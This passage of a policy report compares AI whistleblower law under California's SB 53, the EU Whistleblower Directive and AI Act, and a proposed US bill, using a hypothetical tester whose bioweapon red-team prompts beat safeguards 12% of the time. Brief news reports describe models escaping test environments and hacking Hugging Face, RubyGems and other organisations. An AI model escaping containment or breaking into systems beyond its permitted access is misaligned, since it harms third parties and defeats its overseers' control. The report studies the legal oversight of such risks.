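The law does more to inform employees of their rights. A developer must either display a notice of those rights in its workplaces, with equivalent notice for new and remote staff, or send a written notice every year and make sure each covered employee acknowledges it. In AIWI's interviews, many insiders did not know about or understand their company's reporting system, which suggests that this requirement is worthwhile. Developers have to notify only covered employees, though.

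### Remedies for retaliation

A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The employee must show that a protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons.

Suppose the tester is laid off two months after making a report. Once the tester shows that the report contributed to the decision, the company must show that it would have chosen the tester even without the report. Proving that it needed to cut staff is not enough. The same rule would help a tester whom managers quietly left off an important project, but that tester would still need evidence linking the decision to the report.

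The employee can also ask a court for an injunction, an order that stops the retaliation while the case continues. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and it must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from asserting their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order. The company can still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct.

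A court may award attorney's fees to an employee who wins, but it is less clear whether the employee can also recover back pay or damages. Luskin criticises the law for not specifying back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and notes that it still allows arbitration agreements, which can send disputes to a private arbitrator. The Institute for Law & AI assumes that a successful employee could recover damages, and section 1107.1 preserves remedies available under other state laws. Luskin points to one such remedy, a claim for wrongful discharge against public policy, which has no catastrophic-risk threshold.

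The civil penalty for retaliation is up to $10,000 per violation. It comes from California's older whistleblower law, and SB 53 did not raise it. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that much in about ten and a half minutes. A large developer that breaks its own safety framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million. The prospect of a lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent to retaliation than the $10,000, because a lawsuit would bring publicity and give the employee access to internal documents.

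### What every employee may report

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which applies to every industry, still protects employees outside the covered group. It forbids an employer from punishing an employee who reports what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of law. The report may go to a government or law enforcement agency, a superior, a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation, or a public body conducting an inquiry. Section 1107.1 expressly preserves these rights for noncovered employees.

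SB 53 made the older law much more useful by giving AI developers specific duties whose violation employees can report. Any employee, including a salesperson or an office manager, can now report that a developer has misled the public about catastrophic risk or failed to disclose a critical safety incident to the state. The developer normally has 15 days to disclose such an incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Employees can also report that a large developer has failed to follow its framework or published no risk summary for a new model. According to the Institute for Law & AI, employees had never before been protected for correcting a company's public statements about its framework, although they must take the correction to the authorities rather than to the public.

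Before SB 53, few rules addressed AI safety problems, so an employee who saw a company ignore its own published framework would have struggled to name the law it had broken. This largely answers an objection to the bill from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which argued that existing law already protected people who reported such problems because it covered violations of state and federal rules.

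Section 1102.5 does not cover contractors, although the Institute for Law & AI suggests that some who work full-time for one company on long contracts might persuade a court to treat them as employees. It also protects only reports of legal violations, so it does not protect an employee who reports a lawful danger and is not a "covered employee" under SB 53.

### The tester's three routes

California law offers the tester three possible ways to report the 12 successes in 100 attempts, and they lead to very different results.

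The first is to report a catastrophic danger. Biological weapons are on the list, and one attack could easily injure more than 50 people. The tester would need reasonable grounds to think that the 12 answers gave expert-level assistance and went beyond what is already public. Answers that repeated a textbook would not count, but one that assembled scattered facts into a workable procedure might, because no source would offer the information in a similar form.

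It is harder to tell how likely the attack has to be. The statute sets a minimum size for the harm but no minimum probability. It requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material" and the danger "specific and substantial". The managers would answer that an actual attack remains unlikely. The tester does not have to prove them wrong, because a reasonable belief can be mistaken, but must decide whether to report before knowing whether a judge would find the belief reasonable. The trade groups complained that the standard was "inherently subjective" and unfair to companies. The same uncertainty could keep an employee from reporting, as the Institute for Law & AI fears.

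The second route is to report a false statement or a breach of the framework. Suppose the company announces that its safeguards block 99% of dangerous biological requests, although its managers have seen the tester's result of 88%. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. The company could defend itself by showing that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable under the circumstances, perhaps because the 99% came from a different test. If the framework promises not to release a model that gives dangerous help in more than 5% of attempts, releasing this model would clearly breach it.

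The tester is in a strong position on these facts. The test record and the company's own words are the evidence, so no one has to estimate how many people might die. Colleagues who are not covered employees can report the same violation under section 1102.5. The Attorney General can also sue for the penalty of up to $1 million, which no one else can do.

The tester faces the third case. The framework lets management decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Management looked at the 12 successes, judged the risk acceptable, and published an accurate summary. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before it deploys a model, but it does not define adequacy, so a weak framework is lawful if the company follows it. Legislative staff acknowledged in the Assembly's floor analysis that the bill set no particular standards for these documents.

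With no violation to report, the tester cannot rely on section 1102.5 or the part of section 1107.1 on violations, and is protected only if the tester's fears meet the danger standard. If the tester thinks the safeguards are too weak but cannot reasonably connect them to a catastrophe of the required size, the company may punish the report without breaking either section. A colleague in another department who is not a covered employee could not use the danger standard, however strong the evidence.

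A report might change nothing even if the law protects the employee who makes it. The Institute for Law & AI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour. The Attorney General may pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or a state agency. Any of them might pressure the company, but SB 53 gives none of them the power to hold back the model.

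The law also gives companies an incentive to keep their frameworks vague. If a developer writes a 5% limit into its framework, employees can report it for exceeding that limit, but it is much harder to show that a developer has broken a promise to keep risk "acceptable". A developer can also relax its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies may still choose precise limits to win the trust of customers or regulators, but SB 53 does not reward them for it.

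### How the bill became narrower

Wiener's previous AI bill, SB 1047, would have protected almost everyone who worked on a model, including contractors and advisers. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned the expert report that became the basis for SB 53.

SB 53 also began with broad protections. In July 2025, it protected both employees and contractors who reported risks or noncompliance, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The San Francisco Public Press found that early drafts also covered board members and corporate officers. Most of the narrowing happened in amendments between 2 and 5 September, days before the final votes. These amendments removed contractors and limited the new protection to employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. They also narrowed the definition of some of those incidents to cases in which harm had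 occurred, according to a September Assembly analysis.

Other amendments the same week affected what a whistleblower could achieve. Legislators cut the maximum penalty for companies from $10 million to $1 million, added the exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith, and exempted lawful federal activity. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, so fewer companies have to provide the anonymous channel.

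They also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030. The San Francisco Public Press describes these audits as checks on whether companies followed their own safety plans. They would have helped with the tester's second route by catching broken promises without relying on an employee to report them. They would not have judged whether the plans themselves were good enough, so even the earlier version of the bill included no true adequacy review.

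It is unclear who asked for which change. Wiener told the newspaper that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name those involved. The legislature released letters from companies and organisations but no direct communications with the senator or his staff. Wiener's staff acknowledged talking with TechNet, one of the trade groups that objected to the whistleblower provisions, and said that Anthropic had given technical assistance. Anthropic publicly supported the bill and cited its "clear whistleblower protections" as one reason.

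### The case for and against the limits

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, gave the fullest public defence of narrowing who the bill protects. Gandhi told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people qualified, many more might use the protections unfairly, and that the sponsors took companies' worries about trade secrets and public attacks seriously.

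These worries do not fit the final law well. Section 1107.1 does not protect disclosures to the press. Reports to the Attorney General are exempt from California's public records law, and the Attorney General must strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing them on. Letting contractors use the same confidential route would have added some risk of leaks and unfounded complaints, but it would not have given anyone a new right to embarrass a company in public.

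A better argument for the limit is that people with safety duties can usually judge a danger best. The Institute for Law & AI counts this as an advantage because it should make reports better informed. A regulator with few experts would rather hear from the tester than from someone outside the project. But the argument does not justify leaving out contractors, because frontier developers often hire them for safety tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a model's safeguards). If the tester worked for a contractor, section 1107.1 would not protect them for disclosing the same 12 answers.

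Outside evaluators are best placed to give an independent opinion on a developer's safeguards, but SB 53 does not stop the developer from cancelling their contract or ending their access for giving one. Section 1102.5 may stop evaluators' own employers from punishing them.

The threshold for harm has drawn even more criticism. The law requires a danger to more than 50 people. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a risk of significant harm to one person can be enough under New York's whistleblower law. A proposed federal law would also set no minimum number of deaths. California's single-incident rule excludes a model that might contribute to hundreds of deaths at different times and places. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that supported an early draft, told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". That overstates the burden, because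 employees need only reasonable cause, but few could confidently estimate casualties from a test score.

SB 53's protection depends on the type of danger as well as its size. Suppose a colleague of the tester finds that the model also helps with 12 of 100 requests to attack a power grid. If the fear is that human criminals will direct those attacks, the danger falls outside the law's definition, which includes cyberattacks only when a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. Unlike the tester, the colleague would then be protected only for reporting a broken promise in the framework, not for reporting the danger itself, even if the damage might far exceed $1 billion.

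Supporters can fairly reply that California's general whistleblower law had not covered dangers that broke no law. Wiener called the protection for reports of safety practices that may not violate the law "a very bold new step". It was bold for AI, though whistleblower laws in other industries had covered lawful dangers for years. Bullock and Arnold (2025) had made a more modest case in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a draft of the governor's expert report. They described whistleblower protection as a light-touch measure that helps the government learn about risks without hindering innovation.

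*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, applies similar reasoning to the whole law. AI changes quickly, so rigid rules may soon become outdated, but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives the state ways to check their claims. The report concludes that California still needs to improve its ability to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

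Employees are an important part of that checking, but someone in government has to understand what they report. Before the law passed, legislative staff estimated that hiring enforcement staff might cost the Attorney General's department at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. That would pay for only a few people. Without specialists, the office might reasonably pursue the false 99% claim, which any lawyer can understand, and set aside the tester's warning about an accurately reported 88%.

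### The first year

The public does not know how many employees used SB 53 in 2026. Their reports are confidential, and the Attorney General's first annual report on them is not due until 1 January 2027. It will contain only anonymised and combined information, and must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, security or an employee's confidentiality. It may therefore show how many reports employees made but not whether any led a company to improve a safeguard.

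At first, it was unclear which companies had to comply. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. But Anthropic had described itself during the debate over the bill as one of the developers it would govern.

The first prominent test of SB 53's reporting rules came in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that, according to state officials, the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily, and no whistleblower is known to have been involved. If the company had kept quiet, an employee could not have relied on a breach of the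 incident-reporting rule, because on the state's reading OpenAI had no duty to report. The employee would have needed to find another violation or show a catastrophic danger.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development and to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, including conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. A new duty to monitor models in training would have given employees another violation to report with protection under section 1102.5, although none of the proposals dealt directly with whistleblowing.

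There is no sign that the proposals became law in 2026. OpenAI published them on 21 August, ten days before the legislative session ended. In mid-November, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) still described SB 53 as the state's main law on frontier AI safety, with no binding safety standard that a model must meet before release.

The legislature did act on third-party evaluation, which the expert report had recommended alongside whistleblower protection. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) noted that Newsom had signed bills on independent audits by mid-September. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) names SB 813 and AB 1405 as the main ones. SB 813 creates state-approved organisations that can check AI systems, and AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register from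 2029. Moses points out that neither law requires developers to be audited.

The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on 18 September, described the new organisations as having enough technical expertise to review models for safety risks and recommend improvements. Such an organisation could tell the tester's managers that 12 in 100 is too many, but only if the company invited it in, and the company could ignore the recommendation. The order also asked state agencies for proposals on mandatory verification, auditors placed inside companies, and wider incident reporting. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on 18 November, announced the state's next steps on mandatory standards and oversight. A binding requirement would probably need new legislation, and Moses notes that California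 bills ordinarily take effect the following January.

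## The EU whistleblower directive and the AI Act

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, protects almost anyone who learns of wrongdoing through work, but only if they report a breach of EU law. California, by contrast, protects a small group of employees but lets them report some dangers that break no law. The directive sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. For the tester who got 12 dangerous answers in 100 attempts, the main question is whether weak safeguards can be a breach.

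The whistleblower directive requires EU countries to pass national laws that meet or exceed its minimum standards. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. A tester who sues an employer for retaliation will therefore mostly rely on a national whistleblower law, even if the report concerned the AI Act.

### A wide circle of people

The directive covers employees, self-employed people, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and anyone who works under a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. It also covers former staff, and job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. It extends protection to colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the report, people who help the reporter in confidence, and companies that the reporter owns or works for. Koivula and Koch, in a guide for AI workers, point out that only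 individuals count as helpers, so an organisation that supports whistleblowers does not qualify.

This list fills several gaps in SB 53. A tester who works for a contractor has the same rights as one on the developer's staff. The directive also treats the early cancellation of a contract for goods or services as retaliation. If an employee of an external evaluator reports a developer's weak safeguards and the developer cancels the evaluator's contract in response, both the employee and the evaluator could have a claim, whereas SB 53 would give them none.

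Whistleblowers are protected if they have reasonable grounds to believe, when they report, that their information is true and falls within the directive's scope. They keep this protection even if they turn out to be wrong, but anyone who knowingly reports something false can face penalties. A breach can be an unlawful act or one that defeats the purpose of the rules. A report can rest on reasonable suspicion and can concern a breach that has not happened yet but very likely will.

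The directive does not override rules on classified information or lawyers' confidentiality, and it generally excludes breaches of defence procurement rules. An employee who adapts a model for a military customer would need legal advice before relying on the directive.

### Reporting to the company, an authority or the public

Every company with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel. Governments must encourage people to report internally first if that is likely to work and the person reporting sees no risk of retaliation, but anyone may go straight to an authority instead. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days, assign an impartial person or department to follow it up, and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. National authorities have the same deadlines but may take six months to give feedback in justified cases.

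Each country decides whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. A person who reports anonymously and is later identified is still protected from retaliation.

The recipient has to explain in its feedback what it plans to do and why, but the plan may be to do nothing. The tester's managers, or whoever runs the channel, could meet the deadline by replying within a week that the company had already considered the 12 answers and found the risk acceptable.

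The conditions for going public are much stricter. The directive protects a public disclosure if the person first reported to an authority, either directly or after an internal report, and no one took appropriate action in time. Koivula and Koch's guide suggests that an unanswered internal report is enough, but the directive also requires an external one. People may skip these steps if they reasonably believe the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. They may also skip them if an external report would expose them to retaliation or would probably achieve little, for example because the authority is colluding with the company.

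The 2024 right-to-warn letter called for similar protection for disclosures made after other processes had failed. The directive improves on the letter's wording by adding deadlines, but it does not define "appropriate action". If an authority examines the 12 answers and accepts the managers' explanation, it has arguably acted appropriately, and the tester may have no right to go to a newspaper. The tester could argue instead that a biological attack would do irreversible damage. A judge might accept that, though the managers would reply that nobody is known to be planning one.

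Whichever condition applies, the person must reasonably believe that disclosing the information is necessary to reveal the breach. Publishing the 12% failure rate could meet that test, but publishing the exact requests that got past the safeguards almost certainly would not.

### Retaliation, secrecy and contracts

The directive forbids many forms of retaliation, including dismissal, demotion, negative references, withheld training, ostracism, industry-wide blacklisting and psychiatric referrals. It also forbids transfers of duties and unfair treatment, so it should cover managers who quietly leave a whistleblowing tester off the next important project.

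The tester would also find retaliation easier to prove than in California. Under SB 53, an employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment, which is hard to do without seeing managers' messages. Under the directive, the employee has to show only that they made a report and then suffered a detriment. The court must then presume retaliation unless the employer proves that it had duly justified grounds. California sets a higher standard of proof for the employer once the burden shifts, but the presumption probably helps employees more, because many would struggle to show that their report contributed to the punishment.

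Countries must provide full compensation and allow interim relief while a case continues. They must also penalise anyone who hinders a report, retaliates, brings a vexatious lawsuit against the reporter or reveals the reporter's identity. The directive does not set the size of these penalties, so they may vary widely.

Disclosing a trade secret is lawful if the person meets the directive's conditions and reasonably believes that the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach. This applies to both confidential reports and protected public disclosures. An authority that receives a trade secret may use it only to follow up the report. The directive also protects people from liability for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was a crime in itself. The tester produced the results as part of the job, so this exception should not apply.

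No contract can waive these rights, and the directive specifically rules out arbitration agreements signed before a dispute. A non-disparagement agreement like those OpenAI used before 2024 could not stop a former employee in the EU from reporting a breach. SB 53 has neither rule.

### How the directive came to cover the AI Act

The directive's list of the areas of law it covers includes product safety, nuclear safety, public health and privacy, but not AI. Instead, one sentence in the AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, states that the directive applies to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them.

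Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the European Commission's position before then was that reports of AI Act breaches did not automatically qualify for protection from retaliation. *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (AIWI, 2025) argued that they already qualified, because the AI Act is a product safety law. The disagreement now matters mainly to people who reported before 2 August.

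The EU amended the AI Act only days before that date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records that the amending regulation appeared on 24 July. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) neither changed nor delayed Article 87, but it postponed the main rules for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Employees working on those systems therefore have fewer breaches to report for now, but the delay does not affect the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models.

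The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office alone now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, which would normally include a developer's chatbot. When inspecting a company over such a system, its officials may enter premises in the EU, copy records and ask staff for explanations. A tester who had been afraid to report the 12 answers could therefore tell an inspector about them.

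### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office opened an online reporting tool on 24 November 2025. AIWI, which had given limited advice on its policies, called it the world's first whistleblowing channel specifically for AI. According to the European Commission, the tool is open to people with a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose models or whose AI systems the office supervises. That includes contractors, shareholders and managers as well as employees.

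A whistleblower can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. The tool gives each person a secure inbox, where they can read updates and answer the office's questions without revealing who they are. This would be very useful to the tester, because the office could not send follow-up questions to someone who had mailed an anonymous letter. An official who read about 12 dangerous answers would want to know how the tester had graded them, whether the information was already public and which safeguards were switched on.

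Pingen writes that the office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within fourteen whether it has the authority to handle the case. It gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. AIWI reports that only three staff members receive the reports, and that they need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying details with third parties. The office also voluntarily accepted the confidentiality standards that the directive sets for national authorities, but AIWI could not check whether it follows them.

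Through the tool, the office invites reports of possible violations of the AI Act and of "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", in the wording AIWI quotes. The tester could therefore use the tool without being sure that the company had broken a rule. But the invitation does not widen the directive's protection, so a person who reports a danger without reasonable grounds to think it is a breach has to rely on the office's confidentiality.

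The Commission's page on the tool gives no figures on its use, and none appear to be public elsewhere. The annual statistics that the directive requires will not show how much the tool is used, because they cover only reports to national authorities.

### What the AI Office can do with a report

The AI Office has much stronger powers than any Californian official who might receive the tester's report. Since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model and require a company to reduce risks. In serious cases it can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

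Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office may test a company's model directly if the company's documents leave questions open or if the office's panel of independent scientists raises an alert about a systemic risk. The office can appoint experts from the panel to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the source code.

In the tester's case, the office could demand the record of all 100 attempts and then run its own test. If it made 400 attempts and also got dangerous answers 12% of the time, the plausible range for the true failure rate would narrow from 6–20% to about 9–16%. The office could also ask how quickly the company closes suspicious accounts, which the tester does not know.

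This would come close to an adequacy review, because the office would have the evidence, access to expertise and the power to impose consequences. It would still lack a precise standard, since the AI Act does not state an acceptable failure rate. The Act also does not require the office to approve each model before release, so officials would have to decide that the case deserved such a review.

The office's staff have limited time for such cases. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. That is far more than California's Attorney General is likely to have, but the first round of formal information requests alone went to more than 30 companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

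Those requests went out on 24 August. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with the most powerful models received additional questions about systemic risk. According to Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if those fail. The tester's report might therefore lead first to a conversation between officials and the managers who had called the result acceptable.

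Even so, the managers could no longer refuse to answer. The Next Web reported that, before August, the EU had to ask Anthropic for months until the company agreed to share its Mythos model. A lawyer told the outlet that a company can now face a fine simply for refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation.

Employees could help the office decide which answers to check. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that several civil society groups wrote to EU leaders in November 2026, saying that the most demanding duties still relied on companies' own declarations. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify test results and other claims. If the company told the office that its safeguards worked well but left out the 12 answers, the tester's report would show officials what to ask for.

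An employee can also reveal that a company has told the office nothing. Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that OpenAI had failed to file a report required by the AI Act about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. An employee who knew about the missing report could have disclosed a clear breach, but protection for such a disclosure was still disputed in May.

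### What the Code of Practice asks

Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or in another way. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code. Its safety and security chapter, published in 2025, covers employees' reports and external evaluation.

The chapter asks companies to promote a healthy risk culture. In its examples, staff know where to raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so, and the company reminds them of its whistleblower policy every year. The company also does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe. Since these are examples, a company that missed one could argue that it had promoted a healthy culture in other ways. But the example on retaliation suits the tester better than the directive does, because it covers information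 about risks, not only breaches of law.

The chapter also asks companies to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to the company's own tests. A company may skip this if the model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The company chooses the evaluators and decides what to do about their findings. If the evaluators also got a dangerous answer in about 12% of attempts, the managers would find it harder to dismiss the tester as overcautious, but they could still call the risk acceptable.

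Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether companies keep the promises they made in the Code, including the promise to introduce new safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. That promise is useful, but each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

### Whether the tester has a breach to report

Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. These risks include biological incidents (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

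Suppose again that the company followed its own framework, judged the 12 answers acceptable and published an accurate summary. In California, the tester would have no violation to report and would have to show a catastrophic danger. In the EU, the law itself imposes the duty to mitigate, so a company that follows a weak framework may still be breaking the law. The tester could plausibly allege a breach by reporting that the model often gives serious help towards a biological weapon, that the company knows this, and that it plans a release without stronger safeguards.

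Article 55 requires the managers to mitigate the risk, not to eliminate it. They can reasonably argue that filters which stop 88% of a professional tester's attempts, backed by account monitoring, count as mitigation. They can add that the company signed the Code, followed its procedures and applied the criteria it had set in advance. Pandit told Soares that regulators still need to clarify which mitigation measures they could require, so neither side can cite an official answer.

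The wording of Article 55 also gives the managers some support. It requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity protection but does not apply that word to the duty to mitigate systemic risks. Koivula and Koch's example of a protected report under Article 55 concerns inadequate cybersecurity, where the wording supports the employee. A tester who found that outsiders could easily steal the model's files would therefore have a stronger case than one who found that its filters were weak.

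Even so, the tester has a good chance of qualifying for protection. The directive requires reasonable grounds to believe there was a breach, not proof of one. The Act clearly covers biological risk, the company's own test produced the evidence, and the directive's definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. It would be hard to call the tester's reading unreasonable while regulators have not settled the question. The argument would be much weaker if the model had given one vague answer in 100 attempts.

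It is also unclear how the AI Act applies to a report made before a model's release. The Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company places a model on the market. Yet the Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts had not agreed on how the office can use its powers before a model's release.

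Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It also reported that the case raised doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing. In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how they had changed their safety practices.

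If the company has set a release date, the tester can largely avoid this problem, because the directive also protects reports of breaches that are very likely to occur. The difficulty is greater if the company plans to use the model only internally. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the directive would protect a report about risks from internal use alone. Weak safeguards on an older model may not be a breach yet, because companies generally have until August 2027 to bring models they marketed before August 2025 into compliance.

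### How well countries have carried out the directive

The directive required member states to pass the necessary laws by 17 December 2021. Koivula and Koch found that all of them had done so by July 2025, though the Commission had not yet confirmed that every law met the directive's standards. In a 2024 report that they cite, the Commission found that several countries needed to improve the range of breaches they covered and their protection against retaliation, both of which matter to a tester who reports inadequate AI safeguards.

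Other differences between countries could affect the tester. Some authorities do not accept anonymous reports. Many countries allow public disclosure only as a last resort. Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, had not yet chosen an official to receive reports about AI.

Koivula and Koch also expected some countries to be slow to add the AI Act to their whistleblower laws. Until a country did so, an employer there might argue that national law did not cover a report about Article 55. The tester could answer that Article 87 applies directly because it is part of a regulation, but might have to go to court to establish this. Some of these gaps may have closed since the guide appeared. The available evidence concerns the text of national laws, not how often whistleblowers win their cases.

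When Koivula and Koch wrote, the AI Office had no whistleblower tool, and they thought national authorities would probably offer the strongest protection. It now has one, which makes it a more attractive choice. The directive gives people who report to an EU body the same protection as those who report to a national authority. It is less clear whether six months of silence from the AI Office would entitle the tester to go public, because the deadlines in that rule refer to national authorities. A cautious tester might report to both the AI Office and a national authority.

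### If the tester works in San Francisco

Suppose the same tester works in San Francisco under a US contract. The tester may still use the online tool. If the company offers the model in the EU, the AI Office has authority over the company and could use the tester's report to demand documents, test the model or impose a fine. But the office cannot protect workers in the United States from retaliation, as Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* points out.

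Whether the directive protects a worker depends on where the job is and which law governs the contract. In Koivula and Koch's reading, it covers people who work in the EU, even under a foreign contract, and people who work abroad under an EU contract, so the tester would gain protection by moving to the company's Paris office. AIWI's page on the tool mentions only people whose contracts are governed by EU law. On either reading, the directive does not protect the tester in San Francisco, but it could protect a colleague in Dublin who saw the same test results at work and reported them.

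US law gives little protection to employees who report to foreign regulators such as the AI Office. SB 53 does not cover such reports. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects confidential disclosures to federal, state and local officials, which probably does not include EU officials. AIWI suggests that a report might qualify for protection under the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme if it showed that the company had misled its shareholders. That requires a separate procedure and legal advice, and it would not help if the company had described its safeguards accurately.

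The tester's main defence would be anonymity, but a report about one biological weapons test might not stay anonymous. If the AI Office asked the company for that test's records, managers would know that someone on a small team had talked. Officials could reduce this risk by asking for records of all the company's biological tests from the past year, so the request did not single anyone out. The tester could also send the same evidence to California's Attorney General. SB 53 would protect that second report if it met the law's threshold for catastrophic danger, but the company could still claim it was punishing the tester for the first.

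## The proposed US federal protection for AI whistleblowers

No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Chuck Grassley, introduced the main proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792), in May 2025. The bill would protect people who report a serious danger from AI even if the company has broken no law. The tester who got 12 dangerous answers in 100 attempts wants to make this kind of report.

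### What federal law covers now

The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of danger, but only by government employees. In the private sector, Congress has mostly protected reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing or reports in particular industries. For example, the law protects railway workers who report hazardous conditions and employees of listed companies who report shareholder fraud. Warnings about AI safety generally fall outside these categories, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

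In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a company whose new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from rivals, the company releases the model with safeguards that employees think are easy to get around, and misrepresents its test results. They doubted that an employee who told the government in confidence would have any legal recourse if fired. SB 53 has since made the misrepresentation illegal in California, but a company that released the model with the same weak safeguards and reported its test results honestly might still have broken no law.

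Companies that sell to the government are a partial exception. A 2013 law protects employees of federal contractors who report wrongdoing or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A tester at a developer with a federal contract may already have some protection, though the company would probably argue that the danger was unrelated to the contract. The *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026*, which passed the U.S. Senate in May, would widen a similar law for defence contractors.

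### Who could report, and what

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, regardless of the company's revenue or computing power. It would protect contract testers and salespeople, whom SB 53 leaves out of its protection for reports of danger.

The bill protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the state of the art. This would include poor protection of a leading model's weights, but not a weak filter on help with biological weapons, because that exposes dangerous answers rather than the model itself.

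An AI violation can be a breach of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI. It can also be a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The tester would have to rely on the second definition, because few federal rules cover AI safety.

Inside the company, reports could go to a supervisor or a colleague with the authority to investigate or act. Outside it, they could go to the Attorney General, an appropriate regulatory official, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress, but the press is not a listed recipient.

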